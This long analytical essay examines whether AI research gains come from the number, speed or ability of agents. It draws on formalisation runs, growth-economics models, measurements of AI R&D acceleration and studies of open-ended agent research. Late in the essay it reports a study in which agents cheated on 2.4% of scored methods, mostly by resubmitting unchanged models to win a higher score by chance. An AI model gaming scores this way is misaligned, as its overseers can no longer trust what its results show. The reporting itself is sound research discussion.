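OpenAI's single-agent results point to individual ability. If one agent solves an open problem after one prompt, cooperation between agents cannot explain the result. Results on the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures suggest the same, because OpenAI's October release appears to have solved some that Astra had missed. If those solutions also came from single agents, a stronger model succeeded where repeated attempts by a weaker one had failed. Larger budgets could explain part of the difference.

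This makes Navier–Stokes a poor example of outperforming experts through speed and numbers alone. A model that can solve hundreds of open problems with a single agent on each might already be better than many specialists in their own fields. The 10,000 agents could explore more approaches at once and finish in days instead of decades, but nobody knows how few would have been enough. Nearly 100 agents had already solved the Euler problem, and the larger group started with their solution.

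In the Fermat runs, number and organisation seem to have mattered more. People had already found the proof, so the agents needed only a very large number of smaller arguments that specialists could follow, rather than Wiles's insight. The August agents failed while they were badly organised and succeeded once they had a better way to share the work. Their speed came largely from working in parallel, since one copy would have needed almost two years just to write the text.

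The agents' ability still mattered in the Fermat runs, because they had to construct formal proofs of deep results that nobody had formalised before. They also drew on more subjects than most mathematicians know well. Buzzard noted that the August proof formalises algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory, and he had earlier acknowledged that he could not formalise the theorem alone. In November, a newer model managed without Prove2Me, which suggests that a better model can do some of its own organising. But it was given milestones, which served part of the dependency graph's purpose.

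Of these cases, the August run comes closest to showing that a system can beat expert teams without being smarter than any individual expert. Specialists in the right subjects could probably have formalised any one of its theorems, but they would have needed years to formalise them all. This is an estimate, because no human team attempted the same complete proof.

Smaller formalisation projects show that a large team is not always necessary. Chen and colleagues compare two textbooks whose formal versions are of similar length. 30,000 agents using the older Claude Opus 4.5 formalised one in a week, at a cost of about $100,000. Six agents using newer models formalised the other in 13 days on the Prove2Me platform, with two consumer subscriptions. Chen and colleagues warn that the costs are not comparable, because the subjects and their difficulty differed, and that their data cannot separate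 the effect of the newer models from that of the platform. They leave to future work a test that keeps the model the same and changes only the platform.

### Testing number and ability separately

A clean test of whether the number of agents matters would keep the model, tools, starting material and total tokens the same. In the November run, for example, Anthropic could give one agent the same 60 statements and 47 lemmas and the full two billion tokens. If the lone agent also finished the proof, the other 999 would have only saved time. If it failed repeatedly while the team succeeded, the team would have gained something that a lone agent could not get from the same number of tokens.

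At 100 tokens a second, the lone agent would take about 231 days and fill a million-token context window about 2,000 times. A smaller theorem would be more practical. If it needed 20 million tokens, a lone agent would take a little over two days, so researchers could repeat the test often enough to account for luck.

The test should also include a team of agents that work separately on assigned parts. Comparing this team with one that can communicate would show whether communication helps or whether the agents just need a good division of the work. Researchers could measure the effect of ability by repeating the test with an older model. If 1,000 older agents failed when given the same statements and lemmas, more of the November result would be attributable to the newer model's ability.

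Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents on equal budgets, but only on short tasks. For larger jobs, the closest published comparison is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes an experiment on finding security flaws. A team of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects and shared what they found on a forum. Other agents, using the same model, searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

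With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. However, roughly half of the flaws the team found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, Anthropic judged the number of tokens used per flaw to be comparable. Much of the team's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look, which an experimenter could also give to agents working alone.

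Both methods found the same 12 flaws, but the independent agents also found nine that the team missed, even though the team had a much larger budget. The agents in the team built their own tools and began to specialise. Anthropic expects such teams to overtake independent search, but its figures do not yet show this for the code that both groups searched.

The choice of model also made a large difference. A similar team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, less than a sixth as many as the Mythos Preview team. Part of that gap may be due to how long each team ran, but the result fits the view that adding agents can't make up for a less capable model.

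Ability and number can also affect each other, because some models work better in teams. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours. With two older models, the share of changes merged into the shared program fell steeply as the groups grew. Newer models merged most of their changes, although several did so mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. The games were poor with every model.

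In another test, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, who could choose correctly only by sharing what they knew. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the weaker groups failed at sharing or using the information, not at understanding it.

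Even if two models are equally good at solving problems alone, a thousand copies of one might work together well while a thousand copies of the other waste most of their effort. An experiment that varied only the number of agents would not reveal this difference.

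## Speed, number and talent in models of research output

Growth economists developed a formula that combines speed, numbers and ability to explain how fast technology improves. Forecasters now use it to estimate how much faster research would go if AI systems did most of the work.

### The research production function

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI a version that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Leaving out a constant, the rate of progress is

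L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip. The parallelisation exponent, λ, reflects how much researchers lose by working at the same time, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology improves. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is an ever smaller percentage.

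If a company multiplies its research staff by fifty, and the new researchers are as good as the existing ones, its effective effort rises by a factor of 50^λ, which is about 15 if λ is 0.7 and about 3 if λ is 0.3. The rest is lost to duplicated work and coordination.

A fiftyfold increase in serial speed avoids this penalty. Ten people who think fifty times faster still form only 45 pairs who may need to talk, and each can build on what the others found before. As long as nothing makes them wait (the limit that Amdahl's law describes), they do fifty years of work in one, so speed multiplies the whole formula by 50, whatever the value of λ.

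| Change | Effective effort if λ = 0.7 | Effective effort if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times as many researchers | 15 times | 3 times |
| 50 times the serial speed | 50 times | 50 times |
| Both | 773 times | 162 times |

The thousand mathematicians outnumber the ten specialists by a hundred to one, which multiplies research output by 25 at λ = 0.7 but by only 4 at λ = 0.3. At the lower value, ten copies running at 200 times human speed would produce as much as a thousand running at 50 times.

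Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI system. Shared files and identical training might make it higher than for people, while correlated errors might make it lower. The formula also assumes that any researcher could eventually have any idea, so it can't show whether some ideas are out of reach.

### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much research it takes to keep technology improving. It measures research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as much effort as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, halved about every 13 years.

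Part of this decline may come from crowding. If λ is 0.7, then 18 times as many researchers supply only 7.6 times the effective effort, so ideas about chips became 7.6 times harder to find rather than 18. A small, fast team would avoid the crowding, but ideas would still become harder to find.

A team of fixed size would therefore make less progress in fifty years than was made in fifty years in the past, because past progress relied on a growing number of researchers. Suppose a team improves a technology by 10% in its first year. If it kept improving the technology by 10% a year, the technology would be 117 times as good after fifty years. If β is 1, it would be only six times as good. A team working fifty times faster would get the same sixfold improvement in one year.

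### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the combined effect of speed, number and ability by comparing three AI research companies that use the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
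| Ability | Nobody above today's median | Like a future leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working fifty times as fast as a person and so doing fifty years of work in one calendar year. The question is how much faster it would improve its algorithms than NormalCorp would.

Greenblatt and Lifland begin with the opposite change, and expect NormalCorp to need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is 20 times, which means a year of algorithmic progress in less than three weeks.

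The argument assumes that if taking away speed, staff and talent would badly slow an AI company, adding them should greatly speed it up, unless today's companies happen to be near a point where more labour stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and have no researchers above our median. To the aliens, our companies would look like AutomatedCorp. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster and better researchers would hardly help, and we could be making the same mistake.

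Greenblatt and Lifland concede several asymmetries. Adding staff should bring smaller gains as a company grows, so they gave SlowCorp a fifth as many people as NormalCorp but gave AutomatedCorp fifty times as many. The two changes have about the same size of effect if the exponent λ is 0.7 for the smaller company and 0.3 for the larger one, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

They also accept that a week may be unusually bad for research because people need time to get started. SlowCorp's loss of its best researchers may matter more than AutomatedCorp's gain, which is many more people at the top level but nobody above it. A company that already balances its spending between staff and chips could also lose more from a shortage of staff than it would gain from a surplus. They compare this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much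 water hardly helps.

SlowCorp might also fail because nobody has developed methods for doing research under its conditions. With a year's computing power to use in one week, it would have more than 600,000 chips for each researcher. A company that had always worked that way might do much better. AutomatedCorp would have fifty years to adapt its methods, so SlowCorp's failure is weaker evidence about AutomatedCorp than the symmetry between the two cases suggests.

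The guess of 20 reflects talent as well as speed and number, because AutomatedCorp's researchers match the best human ones. This meets the condition that no copy be smarter than every individual expert, but it also gives the company 200,000 researchers at a level that very few people reach. The mathematicians in the earlier example are only competent professionals. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies have overcome any lack of variety in their ideas. The copies' fifty-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so each one thinks at most about 17 times as fast as a person.

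### When experiments run short

At λ = 0.3, AutomatedCorp has at least 162 times NormalCorp's effective labour, before counting its greater ability. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess is far lower, partly because both companies have the same chips. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training outside the final runs. If labour grows and computing power doesn't, researchers may have far more ideas than they can test.

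How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists often combine two inputs with a formula like

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is effective labour and E is computing power for experiments, with all three equal to 1 at the start. The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. In the table, computing power stays fixed while labour increases.

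| Effective labour | Easier to replace (ρ near 0) | Harder (ρ = −0.2) | Much harder (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 7.1 times the output | 4.9 times | 1.96 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 times | 2 times |

In the last column, the first fifty-fold increase in labour produces almost all the gain that more labour can ever bring. Running copies faster doesn't raise this limit, because extra labour has the same effect whether it comes from speed or numbers.

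Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and computing power replace each other at four AI companies. In their basic model the two were good substitutes, so extra labour would help a lot. In a second model, which counts how many experiments a company can run near the scale of the largest models, neither was much use without the other. Cunningham and colleagues consider these findings inconclusive.

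Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the limit is close. They point out that AI research stayed productive while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program from 2012. That would have been hard if computing power and labor had to stay in a narrow proportion. But this evidence is weaker if the number of experiments near the largest scale is what counts, because the largest models grew too.

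Researchers with few chips could run smaller experiments. They might even aim for a smaller final model and accept weaker performance. However, some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and others help only once a model is large enough. Researchers probably could not have developed methods for training models to reason by experimenting only on models as weak as those of 2019.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine that AutomatedCorp could train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week on 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Researchers could then run many more experiments at that level, but they would still need larger ones to advance beyond the best existing models.

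### Research taste

A laboratory can also get more from its chips by choosing better experiments. Research taste is the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and one in ten leads to an improvement. If better judgment raises that to three in ten, the laboratory gets thirty improvements a month instead of ten, without any more chips or programmers.

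The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published Greenblatt and Lifland's argument, released a model of AI progress at the end of 2025 that separates this skill from coding. The model uses coding labour and computing power to calculate how many experiments a company can run, then multiplies that number by research taste, the average value of each experiment. As AI systems take over coding, the company can run more experiments until it runs short of chips. Each experiment also becomes more valuable as the systems' taste improves.

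Copies with ordinary taste would therefore do best where experiments take few resources. If an excellent researcher is three times as productive as an ordinary one, Jones's formula implies that matching a group of excellent researchers takes about five times as many ordinary ones at λ = 0.7 and 39 times as many at λ = 0.3. For a tenfold difference, the figures are 27 and about 2,150. Ordinary researchers could also match the excellent ones by working three or ten times faster. But if computing power limits output to twice its present level, as in the last column of the table, no amount of extra coding can make up for a threefold difference in taste.

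Fast copies could partly make up for their weaker research taste by planning each experiment for longer, though the extra time may not help, since even a competent researcher can spend months defending a bad idea.

AI systems already seem to have some research taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Choosing the next step in a project is a narrower skill than choosing the project, so the result doesn't show that the model could direct a laboratory.

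### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Shortages of computing power are one case of a more general problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that people should think about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it would add when other things are also in short supply. He listed five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells take a fixed time to grow.
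- Data may be missing, as when physicists have several good theories and no accelerator powerful enough to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need for people's consent slow down what a system could otherwise do.
- Physical laws rule some things out entirely, such as travel faster than light.

Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer animals or less waiting. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. He was imagining millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The speed-up he expected was therefore no larger than the low end of each copy's speed advantage,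 even though the copies would also be numerous and more able than people.

### Whether progress feeds on itself

In AI research, better researchers are also the product. A better model can help to find better algorithms, which lead to a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep progress accelerating even if a company added no people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

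- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort,
- the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more capable models,
- the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficient algorithms.

The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Because of how they convert index points into capability, the second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

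Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% for each point a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

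The calculation is rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If so, the true gain is even further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase, and they expect newer models to add more per point than older ones did. Research inputs are also changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months.

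A loop that passes the threshold can also stall. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly parts of training, Amdahl's law limits the saving to half the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so it might speed up this kind of optimisation for a while without finding the breakthroughs that other parts of AI research need.

### Measured acceleration of AI research

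Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

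Anthropic said publicly that month that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its pace. However, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two times, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

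METR published a longer investigation in November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

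The estimate depends heavily on how the tests are analysed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different methods give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also relies on tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of METR's reasoning.

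The result was still higher than some forecasters had expected. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, provided AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

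Individual workers at Anthropic report much larger productivity gains than the company as a whole achieved. In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Staff estimates had looked too high before. In April, staff reported a fourfold gain, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess that AI helped the company about as much as having its staff work 1.55 times as fast.

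Measurements of code are also hard to convert into estimates of research output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under standard economic models this implies each researcher's output more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

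A doubling of the overall pace of research doesn't show how much computing power limits the gains from extra labour. If labour and computing power are very hard to substitute for each other (ρ = −1), 12 times the labour gives 1.85 times the output, close to METR's estimate. If they are easier to substitute (ρ near 0), 3.6 times the labour would give 1.9 times the output. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a reliable measure of how much effective labour AI adds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, although such a trial would be expensive.

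It's also unclear how much of the doubling came from the number of models and how much from their ability, because Anthropic's models improved while its use of them grew. People also still directed the work. But the models did not have to be better than a good employee in every respect to be useful in large numbers. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a test of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

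## Limits in open-ended scientific work

Models of research output assume that researchers already know what they are trying to improve, but in open-ended research they may not. Perhaps nobody has asked the right question yet, or nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. The answer may also depend on a concept that doesn't exist yet.

A team can only split up a problem that somebody has stated. The thousand mathematicians can divide a theorem into lemmas because they know what the lemmas must together prove. If their owner asks for "something important about prime numbers", they have nothing to divide. Each copy could choose its own question, but someone would then need research taste to decide which of the thousand questions deserve more work.

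Without a verifier, repeated attempts and votes can mislead. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how doctors disagreed for decades about whether excess acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on a bacterial cause nearly stopped. In 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence that bacteria were responsible. A thousand copies of a reasoning system that had read the 1954 study could all have drawn the same reasonable but wrong conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI safety research, where results may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

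A missing concept can make every attempt fail. After mathematicians found formulas for solving cubic and quartic equations in the sixteenth century, they spent more than two hundred years looking for one that solves every fifth-degree equation. Niels Abel proved in 1824 that no such formula exists. Évariste Galois then explained which equations do have one by studying how their solutions can change places, which led to the concept of a group. More people looking for the formula would only have produced more failures. A faster mathematician might have thought of groups sooner, but only one who would eventually have thought of them anyway.

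### Team size and new ideas

A 2019 study by Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans suggests that large teams are not the best source of new ideas. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed citation patterns for 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. Teams of three or fewer more often introduced ideas that disrupted a field, while large teams more often developed existing ones. Small teams also tended to build on older, less popular work.

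The study used the disruption index, which depends on what later papers cite:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

For a given paper, i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. If these numbers are 60, 10 and 30, the index is 0.5, which suggests that the paper has largely replaced the work it built on. If they are 10, 60 and 30, the index is −0.5, and the paper has probably developed that work further.

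Critics say the index penalises papers with many references, and larger teams tend to write longer reference lists. If a later paper has a 2% chance of citing any particular reference, it has an 18% chance of citing at least one from a list of ten and a 64% chance of citing at least one from a list of fifty. A large team's paper could therefore look less disruptive just because its list is longer.

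*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) tests this explanation on about 60 million papers. It reproduces the original result, but finds that larger teams are more disruptive when it compares papers with similar numbers of references. It also finds this with a new index, which scores each paper against one reference at a time and averages the scores.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original index in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, arguing that the new one misclassifies development as disruption. Suppose, as an extreme example, that fifty later papers cite a paper, and each also cites a different one of its fifty references. These citations place the paper in an existing line of work, so the original index cannot be above zero. But each reference is missing from 49 of the fifty papers, so the new index could be as high as 0.96. Lin and colleagues also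 report that larger teams are still more likely to produce strongly developmental work after adjusting for the length of the reference lists.

Team size may have too little effect on disruption to matter in either direction. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) finds that disruption rises very slightly with team size, by 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and 25. Nearly all papers score close to zero, so ranking them by percentile, as Wu, Wang and Evans did, makes small differences look large. It's also unclear whether to adjust for the number of references. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that large teams may affect disruption partly by citing more references, in which case the adjustment would hide some of the real effect. Without it, though, the general growth in citations over time could distort the result.

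Even if Wu, Wang and Evans are right, their result doesn't count against having a thousand copies, because the owner could run them as a thousand separate researchers. It would only be a reason not to organise a search for new ideas in the same way as the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, with everyone working towards one goal.

### Attention in large fields

Researchers who work separately still need to learn of each other's ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They measured how unequally citations were spread among papers and how stable the ranking of the fifty most-cited papers was. In fields that publish many papers a year, the most-cited papers tend to remain the most cited. Scientists there find it hard to get published, read or cited unless they cite work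 that is already widely cited. Chu and Evans conclude that important new papers cannot become known across such a field by gradually gaining readers.

A field's age could also explain this pattern. A young field may try several directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

A field full of AI researchers could have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose each of the thousand mathematicians writes one paper for every month of its own working time. At fifty times human speed, they would write 600,000 papers in a calendar year. In that year, each copy would have fifty working years of its own. If it spent 2,000 hours in each of them reading, and each paper took an hour, it would read only 100,000 papers. More speed would not help, because the copies' writing would speed up as much as their reading.

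The copies would therefore need a way to choose what to read. If they all chose the most-cited papers, they could overlook new ideas just as people do. But their owner could assign copies to read every paper, which would be difficult in a field of human researchers. Having three copies read each of the 600,000 papers would take less than 2% of the copies' time.

### AI tools and the choice of topics

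*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how scientists' use of AI affects what they work on. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, about 311,000 of which used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

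Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by placing each paper in a space where similar papers lie close together, then measuring how widely samples of papers spread out. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than papers that didn't. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than those that cited the same non-AI paper, so they were less likely to form the dense networks typical of emerging fields. The availability of data seems to explain much of the narrowing, because scientists used AI mostly on topics that already had plenty of data. Funding priorities made almost no difference.

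The narrowing is small, and the study cannot establish that AI caused it. The study also mainly covers older methods, such as programs that classify images, and has only preliminary results for language models. It is not independent of the studies on team size and large fields, because all three share an author, James Evans, and rely on publication records.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI are more novel on average and have more impact, although this depends on how scientists use it. This more favourable result is compatible with the earlier one, since each paper could combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group cover fewer topics.

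### Agents with an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents do when they have no score to improve, which publication records don't show. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the original papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions.

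Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and credits for the chips its experiments needed. It could also start other agents to help. The agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty machines. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, which both reviewers said resembled their own early approaches. But the agents abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 36 to 48 hours but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and didn't try a fundamentally different one, although it had 110 hours left. Instead, it argued that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't exist, which its reviewer called "a huge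 leap".

More time probably would not have helped much, because both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. More copies might have helped if someone could have picked out a good paper. AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

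Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether this AI reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything, because both papers it reviewed were bad. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. If a reviewer accepts bad papers, more runs don't make an accepted paper any more likely to be good, just as extra attempts can't make up for software tests that pass faulty programs.

Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to repeat the experiment on detecting changed data. The new agent found a more realistic set of data, but otherwise failed in much the same way. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, which left little for testing its best idea or writing the paper.

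Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers to the questions. The original authors had also spent months on their work. More capable models have appeared since, and the team could not test the strongest Anthropic model available at the time. Some of the team's core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias.

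### Agents with a score to improve

Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a measurable goal. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each problem. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results, and they continued until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

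The best methods reduced all ten problems, with little loss of the general abilities that Chen and colleagues tested. They also did better than the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen. For seven of the problems, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven.

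The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If the scores of human and agent methods followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of four, roughly the number of human proposals per problem, would average about one. The agents could therefore have won without better ideas than the researchers, because they had more attempts and a way to score them.

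The variety of methods mattered surprisingly little. On the flattery problem, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. Across all ten problems, scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from did not improve their results. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods for two of the problems, the scores were as good as before or better. In a broader test of behaviour, however, the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

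Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that is harder to evaluate. They found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, even though the scoring was clear. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

### Ratings of creativity

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, in which teams of people and teams of agents only had to produce ideas for six problems. Some problems were practical, such as reducing plastic waste or persuading employees to stay. Another was about an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry". The 114 human teams each had three or six members, many of them students, and up to 12 minutes for each problem.

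Five trained judges rated 341 ideas from the human teams and 4,541 from the agent teams for novelty and usefulness, without knowing where each idea came from. A language model had first rewritten every idea in about 100 words to hide differences in style. Hu and colleagues multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score between 0 and 1. Agent teams averaged 0.297 and human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. The agents' ideas were much more novel and about equally useful.

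Using several agents accounted for only a small part of this advantage. Single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, which covered 70% to 80% of the gap between the average for human teams and the average for the best agent teams. Teams of six did no better than teams of three. Giving the agents different personalities changed the balance between novelty and usefulness but did not make the ideas more creative overall.

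The judges rated short descriptions of ideas, and nobody tried the ideas out. These results therefore don't conflict with those of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents also began with promising ideas and then failed to develop them. We also can't infer much about what a team of specialists could do in a year from a short discussion among people who may know little about supply chains.

### Solved problems and shared understanding

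Mathematicians have raised a different objection to the results of 2026. After OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Terence Tao wrote that the solution had meant losing "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed, and new targets located". The New Indian Express also quotes Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University as saying he had not yet seen AI make the kind of creative leap that produces new mathematics. Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University admired the result but noted that the agents had followed an approach mathematicians had been developing for years.

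According to Hindustan Times (2026), 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter about how AI companies use unsolved problems to test their models. They warned that this practice could end promising lines of research early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have since signed the letter.

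It's too early to know whether the agents had new ideas. OpenAI said its agents had solved 372 problems by October, but only 127 of the solutions came with code that checks the logic, and OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for only ten. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long, so mathematicians may need years to work out what is new in them. They could look, for example, at a claimed proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya maximal conjecture, which is closely related to work that won Hong Wang a Fields Medal in July.

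Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and also advises OpenAI on its mathematical results, told Hindustan Times that a problem's importance eventually depends on the new avenues it opens up. A proof assistant can confirm a proof in hours, but it can't measure this kind of importance. Extra copies of a reasoning system could explore the new avenues sooner, but someone would still have to decide which avenues matter.

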